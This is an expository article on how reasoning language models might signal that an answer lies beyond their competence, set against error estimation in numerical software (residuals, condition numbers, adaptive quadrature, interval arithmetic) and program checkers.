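# Can reasoning models reliably signal that they are beyond their competence?

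## What does it mean for a reasoning model to be beyond its competence?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) made the approach famous, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) was the first highly capable reasoning model whose chains anyone could read. Developers build these models mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with known answers, and training makes the chains that end in a correct answer more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's chains typically restate the problem, break it into parts, reach an interim result and then rework or recheck that result, sometimes many times.

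A reasoning model's wrong answer can look just like a right one. Numerical software that solves equations for engineers often returns an estimate of its own error and warns the user when that estimate is unreliable. The counterpart for a reasoning model would be a warning signal, which is any quantity, reported by the model or computed from it, that is intended to show that its answer is likely to be wrong.

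A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The same question can therefore lead to different chains and different answers when asked twice. The model computes the probabilities through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its internal activations. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can record these activations, but customers of commercial services usually can't.

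### Competence as a probability

Since the output is random, whether a model "can" answer a question is a matter of degree. Its competence on a question is the probability that it answers correctly under a fixed setup, meaning a given prompt, a given set of tools and a given token budget (the amount of text it may process or write). Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimate this in the obvious way, by putting the question K times and counting:

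$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{K}$$

The number of attempts, K, was 50 for small models but only 5 for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, because each attempt requires a full chain of thought. With five attempts, the estimate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so it is coarse.

Marjanović and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on multiplication, using forty pairs of numbers at each size, with six attempts per pair and up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. It always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, got some products right and some wrong from seven to eleven digits, and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve. With no sharp line between success and failure, someone has to choose a cut-off for "beyond its competence". In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) counted a maths question as within a model's ability if at least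 one of five attempts was right, but required three of five for multiple-choice questions, where a guess is more likely to be correct. Under the maths rule, a question that the model gets right only 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of counting as solvable.

The limits of a model's competence also depend on its setup. With a Python interpreter, a model can multiply twenty-digit numbers in one line of code. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove a general version of this. If a solution needs an m-bit value from an idealised hash function, whose outputs look random to anyone who hasn't computed them, a model with the tool gets the value in one call, while a model without it has to guess and is right with probability $2^{-m}$. They also show that code can save tokens. A loop over ten million cases takes a few dozen tokens as code, but working through the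 cases in prose would exceed any realistic token budget. In their experiment on 512 hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each, 15.4% of the problems were solved only with the interpreter and 1.8% only without it. The version with the interpreter had also had extra training, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

Raising the token budget alone can greatly extend the limit of a model's competence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, raised the budget on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 percentage points across six models, though on only twelve problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points.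 On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. These gains overstate the change in competence as defined above, because the study counted a problem as solved if any of a run's submissions was correct, and in half of the runs the software told the model whether each submission was right. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. The effect of more reasoning also varies by model. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), moving from the low to the high reasoning setting raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's score on 161 agent tasks by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's score stayed within a range of 3.7 points.

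Any report of a warning signal's accuracy should therefore state the model's setup, because a signal that was accurate for a model without tools may be very inaccurate once the model can use them.

### Never, sometimes, and no answer at all

The appropriate warning depends on whether a model never solves a given question or solves it sometimes. If it never succeeds, more attempts under the same setup are a waste, and the user needs to know to give the question to someone else or give the model a different tool. If it sometimes succeeds, the question is worth attempting, but the warning has to apply to individual answers because some are right and others are wrong.

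Sampling can't fully distinguish problems a model can never solve from those it solves only rarely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical rule of thumb that if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3/128, or about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The paper treats questions below that rate as out of reach, questions at 12.5% or more as feasible (one expected success in eight attempts), and everything in between as transitional. It also shows how a model can fail at a problem while being passable at every part of it. If a solution takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that probability rises to about 17%. But even at 0.24%, there is about a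 27% chance that at least one of 128 attempts will be correct.

Some questions have no answer, so competence in the ordinary sense doesn't apply, and the right response is to report the fault in the question. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) built matched sets of solvable and impossible problems. For mazes, they found a point that every route passed through, blocked it, and confirmed by search that no route remained. For competition mathematics, they had a language model add a contradiction to a solvable problem, then checked the test problems by hand. Gemini 3 solved 95% of the solvable mathematics problems but flagged only 21% of the contradictory ones. On the puzzles, where a systematic search exposes the impossibility, it flagged at least 90% in every category. So, at least in mathematics, skill at solving problems is poor evidence of skill at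 noticing flawed ones, although the test had only 47 contradictory problems.

### Confidence and difficulty

How hard a question is depends on who is attempting it, so a model's confidence may not match how hard people find the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems for which they had both secondary-school students' results and GPT-OSS-20B's success rates. They trained a small classifier on the model's activations to predict its success, and compared the predictions with how hard the students had found each problem. The correlation fell from about 0.65 at the model's low reasoning setting to about 0.45 at its high setting. More reasoning had let the model solve problems that students find hard, so human difficulty became a worse guide to where the model fails.

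Confidence can also fail to reflect how much worse the model itself does on harder problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence and tested it on an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Difficulty for humans, the model's competence and its confidence are separate quantities. A warning signal is useful only to the extent that it tracks competence or, better still, whether the particular answer is correct.

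### Where a warning can come from

There are five sources.

- Stated confidence is a probability of being correct that the model gives in words or numbers along with its answer. It's cheap and works through any interface.
- Token probabilities are the numbers behind the sampling. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. Commercial interfaces may withhold these numbers, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes. Reasoning models add a snag: the chain has often reached the answer before the model writes it out formally, so the final tokens can be near-certain whether or not the chain was sound.
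- Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. The usual method, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) follows, draws K full chains and takes the most common answer. It costs K times as much as a single run, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as likely failure, from the internal activations. Researchers train it on questions where they already know whether the model succeeded. It can give its warning before the model has written a word, but it requires access to the model's internals.
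- An outside check tests the answer without trusting the model: substituting a root back into its equation, running a program's tests, or searching a maze.

### Scoring a warning signal

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table below uses invented data to show two signals for each answer: the model's stated confidence, which is always 0.7, and the agreement across ten samples.

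| Answer | Correct? | Stated confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | yes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 5 | yes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 6 | no | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 7 | yes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | yes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 9 | no | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | no | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: answers with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

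$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Stated confidence is 0.7 for all ten answers, so they fall in one bin. Seven of the ten are right, so the calibration error is zero. Agreement sorts the same answers into three bins. Five of the six answers at 0.9 are right, both answers at 0.5 are right, and both at 0.2 are wrong. Weighting each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the answers gives an error of 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.18. By this measure, agreement is mediocre and stated confidence is perfect, even though stated confidence is the same for every answer.

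The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Stated confidence gets (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21, and agreement gets 0.144. Agreement now ranks ahead of stated confidence, reversing the earlier order, because the Brier score also rewards a signal for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

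That ability is discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains AUROC most simply, as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Here there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Stated confidence ties on all of them and scores 0.5, which is chance. Agreement ranks answers 9 and 10 below every right answer, which contributes 14 pairs. Answer 6 ties with five right answers and outranks the other two, which adds 2.5, so the total is 16.5/21, or 0.79. AUROC has the opposite limitation to calibration error. It depends only on the ranking, so a model could raise all its confidences by the same amount and get the same score.

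Coverage and selective risk describe what happens when a system declines to answer below some threshold. If it gives C right answers and E wrong ones out of N questions, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

With stated confidence, the model can either answer everything, at a risk of 30%, or answer nothing, which leaves the risk undefined, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. With agreement, a threshold of 0.5 gives a coverage of 80% and a risk of 12.5% (1/8). Raising the threshold to 0.9 drops two right answers but keeps answer 6, which is wrong, so coverage falls to 60% and risk rises to 16.7%. Answer 6 is a confident error, a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high confidence. Any agreement threshold that removes it also removes five right answers.

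Real signals behave like the constant column too often. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared signals on 842 questions, of which small Qwen2.5 models got 28% right. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of agreement (0.037 against 0.070), mostly because it stayed near the overall success rate. Agreement had twice the sorting power and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Those weren't reasoning models, but when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to report its confidence, calibration error fell and AUROC did not improve. Yang and colleagues trained a model to choose whether to attempt a maths question or pass it on. It attempted 82.4% of the questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its choices were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every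 question.

Small samples distort these measures. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) warns that even a perfectly calibrated signal shows some calibration error when there are few answers. If a model always gave a confidence of 0.7 and each answer had a 70% chance of being right, ten answers would show an error of about 0.11 on average, so the zero in the table is partly luck. AUROC is unreliable when errors are rare. Ferdous reports 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probabilities on 100 clean photographs, but the model was right on 99 of them, so each figure reflects only how the single wrong answer ranked against the correct ones.

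### How strong a claim

Evidence about warning signals supports claims of very different strength, and it's easy to slide from a weak one to a strong one.

The strongest form is a guarantee for the individual answer, which requires a certificate, evidence that anyone can check without trusting the model. In the puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, evaluating a proposed expression shows whether it equals 24. To show that no solution exists, Peng and colleagues had a program try every possible expression.

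A guarantee on average over a population of questions is weaker. An engineer takes a calibration set of questions with known answers and picks the threshold so that selective risk stays below a limit such as 5%. Under suitable conditions, the limit also holds across similar questions outside the set. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) belongs to this line of work. But half of the answers on a rare topic could be wrong if errors on common topics are rare enough to keep the average below the limit. A user also can't tell whether a particular answer is one of the 5% that may be wrong.

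A correlation between low confidence and errors on some benchmark is weaker still. AUROC measures this correlation but doesn't limit the error rate at any confidence level. It can also change with how much the model reasons. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of their probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

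A signal that merely correlates with errors misses answer 6 in the table, and a guarantee on average counts it as part of the permitted 5%. Only a check on the answer itself would catch it. Numerical software is designed to provide this kind of check, using residuals (how far a computed solution is from satisfying its equation) and condition numbers (how far a small change in the data can move the exact solution) to bound the error of each solution it returns.

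## How does numerical software detect that its own answer is unreliable?

A program can't directly measure the error in its answer because it doesn't have the exact answer to compare it with. Numerical analysts instead use quantities that the program can compute and that bound the error, or at least indicate its size. For an equation, these are the residual and the condition number. An integral has no equation to check the answer against, so the program computes it twice, once with less computation and once with more, and compares the results.

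### Residuals and condition numbers

Consider two equations in two unknowns:

$$\begin{aligned} x_1 + x_2 &= 2\\ x_1 + 1.0001\,x_2 &= 2.0001\end{aligned}$$

The exact solution is (1, 1). Suppose a program returns (2, 0). Both left-hand sides then equal 2, so the first equation holds and the second is off by 0.0001, giving a residual of (0, 0.0001). The answer almost satisfies the equations, but it is useless because its forward error, the distance from the exact solution, is 1 in each unknown.

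The reason is that the two equations describe nearly parallel lines. The lines cross at (1, 1), but they stay so close together that a point far from the crossing can still lie almost on both. The condition number puts a figure on this. Write the system as $Ax = b$, call the computed solution $\hat{x}$, and let the residual be $r = b - A\hat{x}$. Since $b = Ax$, the residual equals $A(x - \hat{x})$, so the error is

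$$x - \hat{x} = A^{-1}r.$$

Double bars denote size. The size of a vector here is its largest entry, ignoring signs, and the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The equation above gives $\|x-\hat{x}\| \le \|A^{-1}\|\,\|r\|$, and $b = Ax$ gives $\|b\| \le \|A\|\,\|x\|$. Combining the two,

$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|}{\|x\|} \;\le\; \|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\| \cdot \frac{\|r\|}{\|b\|}.$$

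The relative error is at most the condition number, $\|A\|\,\|A^{-1}\|$, times the relative residual. In the example,

$$A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10001 & -10000\\ -10000 & 10000 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the two sizes are 2.0001 and 20,001, and the condition number is about 40,000. The relative residual is 0.0001/2.0001, or about 0.00005. Multiplying them gives a bound of about 2, and the true relative error is 1. The bound is too pessimistic by a factor of two, but it gives the right warning, which is that the answer may not have a single correct digit.

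If the second equation were $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, the lines would cross at right angles, the solution would still be (1, 1), and the condition number would be 2. A residual of 0.0001 would then guarantee a relative error of at most 0.0001.

A good solver would not return (2, 0) for the original system. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, and a good solver usually leaves a relative residual near $10^{-16}$. Even with a condition number of 40,000, the relative error is then at most about $4 \times 10^{-12}$. But as the condition number approaches $10^{16}$, this bound approaches 1, and the answer may be unreliable. Programs for linear systems can therefore estimate the condition number while they solve and print a warning if it is too large. They usually estimate it rather than compute it exactly, because the exact value requires the inverse matrix, which takes more work than solving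 the system.

### Backward error

The wrong answer, (2, 0), would be the exact solution if the 2.0001 on the right-hand side were 2. The program has, in effect, solved a problem that differs from the original by 0.005% in one number.

Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, turns this into a definition. If $f$ is the function that takes the data $d$ of a problem to its exact solution, the backward error of a computed answer $y$ is the smallest relative change in the data that would make $y$ exactly right:

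$$\eta(y) = \min\{\,\epsilon : y = f(d+\Delta d),\ \|\Delta d\| \le \epsilon\|d\|\,\}.$$

When only the right-hand side of a linear system may change, the backward error is the relative residual. So the bound above is a special case of a rule of thumb Higham gives: the forward error is roughly at most the condition number times the backward error.

Separating the two factors helps locate the source of an error. A large backward error suggests a bad algorithm or a bug. If the backward error is tiny and the condition number is huge, the algorithm worked well but the problem itself is sensitive, so a better algorithm may not help. If the 2.0001 came from an instrument accurate to three decimal places, for example, (2, 0) would fit the measurements as well as (1, 1) does, and only measurements from a better instrument could distinguish them. Higham writes that a solution is as good as anyone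 can expect once its backward error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data.

James Wilkinson developed this kind of analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. Hammarling and Higham recount that during the Second World War he solved twelve equations on a ten-digit desk calculator. He eliminated the unknowns until one equation in one unknown remained, and its coefficients began with four zeros. That left six meaningful digits, so he expected at most six correct figures in the solution. He then computed the residuals as a check and was surprised at how small they were. Small residuals are compatible with the loss of digits because elimination can produce an accurate solution to a slightly different system.

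Some computed answers are not the exact solution to any nearby problem, so their backward error cannot be measured. Higham's example is a table made by multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of another. In an exact table, every row is a multiple of every other row, but rounding usually destroys this pattern. No change to the two lists could then produce the rounded table exactly.

### Adaptive refinement

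An integral is the area under a curve, and a program usually estimates it from the function's values at a few points. Simpson's rule uses the two ends of the interval and its midpoint $m$:

$$S_1 = \frac{b-a}{6}\,\bigl[f(a) + 4f(m) + f(b)\bigr].$$

The rule is exact for polynomials up to the third degree. For other smooth functions, the error is proportional to the fifth power of the interval's width times the function's fourth derivative. Applying the rule to each half of the interval and adding the results gives a finer estimate, $S_2$. If the fourth derivative is roughly constant, each half has about 1/32 of the original error because it is half as wide, so the two halves together have about 1/16.

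If the fine estimate has error $E$, the coarse one has error $16E$, and they differ by $15E$. Dividing the difference by 15 therefore gives the error of the fine estimate without anyone knowing the exact integral:

$$E \approx \frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{15}.$$

Gonnet (2010), in *A Review of Error Estimation in Adaptive Quadrature*, credits Kuncir with the first genuinely adaptive routine for quadrature (numerical integration), published in 1962. Kuncir didn't divide by 15, so his routine overstated the error by that factor on smooth functions. Lyness added the division in 1969. Gonnet thinks leaving it out provides a useful safety margin when the fourth derivative varies.

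How well the formula works depends on the function. The table shows three integrals from 0 to 1.

| Function | Coarse estimate | Fine estimate | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^4$ | 0.208333 | 0.200521 | 0.000521 | 0.000521 |
| $e^x$ | 1.718861 | 1.718319 | 0.0000362 | 0.0000370 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.638071 | 0.656526 | 0.00123 | 0.01014 |

The estimated error is exactly right for $x^4$, whose fourth derivative is constant. For $e^x$, the fourth derivative nearly triples across the interval, but the estimate is still within about 2%. For the square root, the estimated error is too small by a factor of eight because the slope is infinite at zero, which violates the assumption of smoothness.

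An adaptive routine uses these estimates to decide where to do more work. If the estimated error on an interval is below the user's tolerance, the routine accepts the fine estimate. Otherwise it halves the interval and repeats the procedure on each half with a smaller tolerance. Some routines instead keep a list of the pieces and always split the one with the largest estimated error. Either way, most of the work goes to the parts where the function is difficult. Gonnet points out that if the error estimates were exact, both procedures would converge to the right answer for any function that has an ordinary (Riemann) integral, so a wrong result comes from a wrong error estimate.

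The routine can also give a useful warning when it keeps subdividing without reaching the tolerance. In *Adaptive Quadrature*, Gander and Gautschi (2000) used the numerical package MATLAB to integrate $\sqrt{x}$ from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$. Its routine evaluated the function 800 times and returned 0.66666579, which is correct to about six digits. It also warned that it had reached its subdivision limit and correctly reported that a singularity (a point where the function or its slope becomes infinite) was likely.

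### When both estimates miss the same thing

In the next example, the routine fails without warning. The integrand is $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, plus a triangular spike centred at 0.3 with a base of 0.001 and a height of 2,000. The spike has an area of 1, so the true integral is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The coarse and fine Simpson estimates together use the points 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At those points the spike is zero and the integrand equals $x^2$, for which Simpson's rule is exact. Both estimates are therefore 1/3. Their difference, and so the estimated error, is zero, and the routine stops. The true error is 1, three times the answer it returned. A stricter tolerance wouldn't help, because the estimated error would still be zero.

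Slightly more than a thousand evenly spaced points would catch this spike, because points less than 0.001 apart must include one inside its base. But a narrower spike would need more, and no fixed number is enough for every spike. For any deterministic routine, even one that chooses its points as it goes, we can record every point it uses on $x^2$ and add a spike between two of them. The routine will get the same values as before, choose the same points, and return the same answer with the same estimated error.

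Blue (1977), in *Automatic Numerical Quadrature*, says that no routine can guarantee success, even with perfect arithmetic. Corliss and Rall (1985), in *Adaptive, Self-Validating Numerical Quadrature*, use a less strict standard: a reliable routine either reaches the requested accuracy or reports that it hasn't. Citing de Boor, they say that even this is impossible in general for a routine that uses only function values at finitely many points.

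To measure how often this happens with less contrived functions, Gonnet tested eight error estimators on functions with jumps and singularities at random positions, 10,000 times at each tolerance. He counted the cases in which the estimated error was within the tolerance but the true error wasn't. For a function with an infinite peak and a tolerance of 10%, Kuncir's estimator failed in this way 33% of the time, and one by Gander and Gautschi failed 44% of the time. The estimator from QUADPACK, a widely used library, failed only 0.5% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.1%, all three failed in 0.5% of cases or fewer. For a function that jumps from 0 to 1, however, QUADPACK's estimator failed in 0.3 to 0.5% of cases at every tolerance from 10% down to $10^{-12}$, partly because the jump sometimes fell between the end of the interval and the nearest sample point, where it didn't affect any of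 the sampled values.

Small failure rates add up when a routine makes many estimates. Gonnet also integrated a staircase function with dozens of steps, 1,000 times with different endpoints, using QUADPACK's estimator in a simple recursive program. It missed the requested accuracy 753 times, usually because one or more jumps went undetected in a single piece. Two new estimators of Gonnet's succeeded every time, with about the same number of function evaluations. They compare the curves that the coarse and fine rules fit through the sample points, not just the areas under them. This makes accidental agreement much rarer, because two different curves often have the same area. On an easy, smooth test function, all three estimators led to correct answers, but the new ones needed more than twice as many evaluations. They also still fail on infinitely many functions. One is the spike at 0.3, which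 they miss because none of their initial sample points falls on it.

Accidental agreement also occurs without any sampling. Rump (2010) gives this expression, with $a = 77617$ and $b = 33096$:

$$21b^2 - 2a^2 + 55b^4 - 10a^2b^2 + \frac{a}{2b}.$$

Single, double and extended precision, which carry about 7, 16 and 19 digits, all give approximately 1.1726. The true value is about −0.827, so even the sign is wrong, though most people would take the agreement as confirmation. The first four terms add up to exactly −2, but the two largest are 20-digit numbers that almost cancel, and rounding turns the −2 into 0 in all three precisions. That leaves only $a/(2b)$, which all three compute correctly.

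### Rigorous bounds

An error estimate is a good guess that relies on assumptions about the function, whereas a rigorous bound is proven for the particular computation, and the true error can't exceed it if the program and hardware work as specified. In the general method Rump describes for obtaining such a bound, mathematicians prove a theorem whose assumptions a computer can check, and the program then checks them for the problem at hand. If the check succeeds, the theorem's conclusion holds; otherwise, the program reports that it couldn't determine whether the conclusion holds.

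The usual tool is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. The sum of $[a, b]$ and $[c, d]$ is $[a+c,\ b+d]$, and the difference is $[a-d,\ b-c]$. Each result covers every possible combination of values from the two intervals. Computers round most results, but as Kearfott (2018) explains, modern hardware can round the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The computed interval then always contains the exact result.

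This can turn Simpson's rule from an estimate into a bound. On the interval from 0 to 1, the error of the fine estimate is exactly $f^{(4)}(\xi)/46080$, where $f^{(4)}$ is the fourth derivative and $\xi$ is an unknown point in the interval. An ordinary routine has to guess the size of this term, but an interval program computes limits for the fourth derivative over the whole interval. For $e^x$ the limits are 1 and about 2.718, so the error must lie between 0.0000217 and 0.0000590. Subtracting these from the fine estimate in the table places the integral between 1.718259 and 1.718298. The true value, 1.718282, must fall in this range because the limits hold across the whole interval, not only at the sampled points.

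Interval arithmetic also can't miss the spike. The spike's formula is $\max(0,\ 2000 - 4{,}000{,}000\,|x-0.3|)$, and evaluating it on the whole interval at once gives the range from 0 to 2,000. Adding $x^2$ gives a range from 0 to 2,001, so the first bound on the integral is $[0, 2001]$. This bound is correct but too wide to be useful, and its width shows that more work is needed. Subdividing the interval narrows the bound, and pieces of width 0.0001 around 0.3 reduce the uncertainty from the spike to about 0.4. The impossibility result doesn't apply here because the method uses the formula or program that defines the function, rather than only its values at points. For the same reason, it wouldn't help with readings from an instrument.

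Rump compares ordinary and interval methods on the integral of $\sin(x + e^x)$ from 0 to 8, a function that oscillates hundreds of times. MATLAB's ordinary routine returned 0.2511 without a warning, but the true value is 0.3474. A simple interval version of Simpson's rule gave $[-51, 52]$ with about 4,000 subintervals and $[0.14, 0.55]$ with about 16,000. A more refined interval routine found the value to about eight digits in 1.27 seconds, compared with 1.77 seconds for MATLAB's routine. On two smoother functions, which both routines handled well, the interval routine was 12 to 16 times slower.

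Interval arithmetic often gives bounds that are too wide. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is zero, but the subtraction rule treats the two copies of $x$ as independent and gives $[-1, 1]$. A wide interval may therefore come from a poor choice of formula rather than a difficult problem. For example, the quadratic equation $x^2 + 10^8x + 1 = 0$ has a root very close to $-10^{-8}$. When Rump computed it with the standard school formula, ordinary arithmetic returned $-0.745 \times 10^{-8}$ with no warning. Interval arithmetic returned $[-1.491, -0.745] \times 10^{-8}$, which is wide but contains the root. An algebraically equivalent formula that avoids subtracting nearly equal numbers gives an accurate root, so the difficulty came from the school formula.

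In other cases the bound is wide because the problem itself is sensitive. A function may touch zero without crossing it, and the flatter it is there, the further a small rounding error can move the root. Rump made a root flatter by raising a function to higher powers and expanding the formula. For the original function, the program located the root to within about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. The radius of the bound grew to about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for the second power and 0.0015 for the fourth, and for the fifth the program returned no bound. The fourth-power radius was close to the uncertainty that the root's sensitivity made unavoidable, which was about 0.0003.

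Linear systems can have rigorous bounds as well, without any need to trust an estimated condition number. The program computes an approximate inverse $R$ and checks that $\|I - RA\|$ is less than 1, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A short calculation then proves that the system has exactly one solution and that

$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \le \frac{\|Rr\|}{1 - \|I - RA\|}.$$

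For the first example in this section, taking $R$ as the exact inverse makes $\|I - RA\|$ zero and $Rr$ equal to $(-1, 1)$. The error bound is then 1, which equals the true error. Adding $Rr$ to the wrong answer, (2, 0), gives the correct one, (1, 1).

### What these tools require

To check an answer by its residual, one has to substitute it into the right equation. Rump illustrates this with Emden's equation, which models a heated metal band. To solve it on a computer, one replaces the continuous band with a grid of points, here 64 intervals by 32. The original equation provably has only one non-trivial solution, which is symmetric about the centre, but the grid equations also have a lopsided one. Rump's computed lopsided solution has a relative residual of about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, and a rigorous method confirms that it solves the grid equations. It can't be close to the solution of the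 original equation, but its residual is still small because the residual measures only the fit to the grid equations.

All of the tools also require a distance between answers. Forward error, tolerance and the comparison of coarse and fine estimates all involve subtracting one answer from another and measuring the size of the result. That's easy for numbers, but two surnames or two proofs from a language model have no obvious difference to measure. Even with numbers, the choice of distance matters. If the solution is (1, 0.000001) and a program returns (1, 0.000002), the relative error is one in a million when size is measured by the largest entry, but the second entry is twice what it should be. A user who cares about small entries needs a different measure.

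Estimates from sample points require a known limit on how abruptly the function can change between those points. If a user knew that the fourth derivative of the function in the spike example never exceeded 1,000, they could conclude that Simpson's fine estimate was within 0.022 of the true value. That limit would also rule out the spike, because even a smoothed spike with the same base and area would have a fourth derivative above $10^{17}$ somewhere.

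Software can also destroy regularity. The manual of the NAG numerical library warns about this for double integrals, citing Lyness's 1983 paper *When Not to Use an Automatic Quadrature Routine*. An obvious way to compute a double integral is to nest one adaptive routine inside another. The inner routine may choose different points each time the outer variable changes slightly, so its small errors change abruptly. The outer routine then has to integrate a jagged function, even if the original was smooth, and may be unable to reach the requested accuracy. A fixed rule for the inner integral avoids this because its error changes smoothly with the outer variable.

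Finally, a program can convert the difference between two estimates into an error estimate only if it knows how fast the estimates converge. The factor of 15 is correct only if halving the intervals divides the error by 16. For $\sqrt{x}$, halving divides the error by only about 2.8, so the right divisor is about 1.8. Using it would have given an estimated error of 0.0101, almost exactly the true figure. A program can test the rate by computing a third, finer estimate and taking the ratio of successive differences. De Boor's CADRE routine, which Gonnet describes, did this in 1971 with a simpler rule than Simpson's. For that rule, a ratio near 4 indicates a smooth function and a ratio near 2 indicates a jump. A steady value elsewhere between 1 and 4 suggests a singularity, and the routine adjusts its formula accordingly. If the ratio fits none of these patterns, the difference between two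 estimates no longer indicates the size of the remaining error.

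## Can a model's answer be checked the way a residual checks a solution?

A residual is a good check for two reasons. First, computing it takes far less work than solving the equations. For a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns, it takes about a million multiplications, while elimination takes roughly 330 million. Second, it depends only on the equations and the answer, so a bug in the solver can't affect how it is computed. Some questions allow a check with both properties on a reasoning model's answer, and for those the model's confidence no longer matters.

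### Substitution and tests

The simplest check is to substitute the answer back into the problem. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article about programs that justify each of their results, begins with the example of subtraction, where $a - b = c$ can be checked by adding $b$ to $c$ and seeing whether the sum is $a$. A school can check a timetable from a language model in a similar way, by confirming that no teacher or room has two classes at once.

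Substituting an answer into a problem's constraints confirms only what those constraints express. If a model proposes a shortest route between two cities, adding up the roads confirms the route's length but doesn't rule out a shorter one. A similar asymmetry appears in satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. An assignment that makes the formula true is enough to verify a "yes", but a "no" needs a proof that covers every assignment. Many solvers produce such proofs in a form that a simple program can check, but nobody can guarantee that the proofs will be short.

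A little extra output can make a hard check easy. A sorting program's output must be in order and must contain exactly the items of the original list. Checking the order takes one pass, but checking the items is about as hard as sorting. If the program also reports where each item came from, one more pass is enough to check the items.

When the answer is a program, the usual check is to run it on test inputs with known outputs. Passing guarantees correct behaviour only on those inputs. Numerical integration has the same weakness, since a routine can be exactly right at every sample point and still miss a spike between them.

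### Program checkers

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed an alternative in the late 1980s, which is to check each output as the program produces it. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition. A checker for a problem takes any program that is meant to solve it, an input, and a number $k$ that sets the confidence level. It must satisfy two conditions:

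- If the program is right on all inputs, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.
- If the program is wrong on this input, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict. Kompella and Adleman add that a useful checker must run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Otherwise every problem would have a trivial checker that solves it again and compares the answers.

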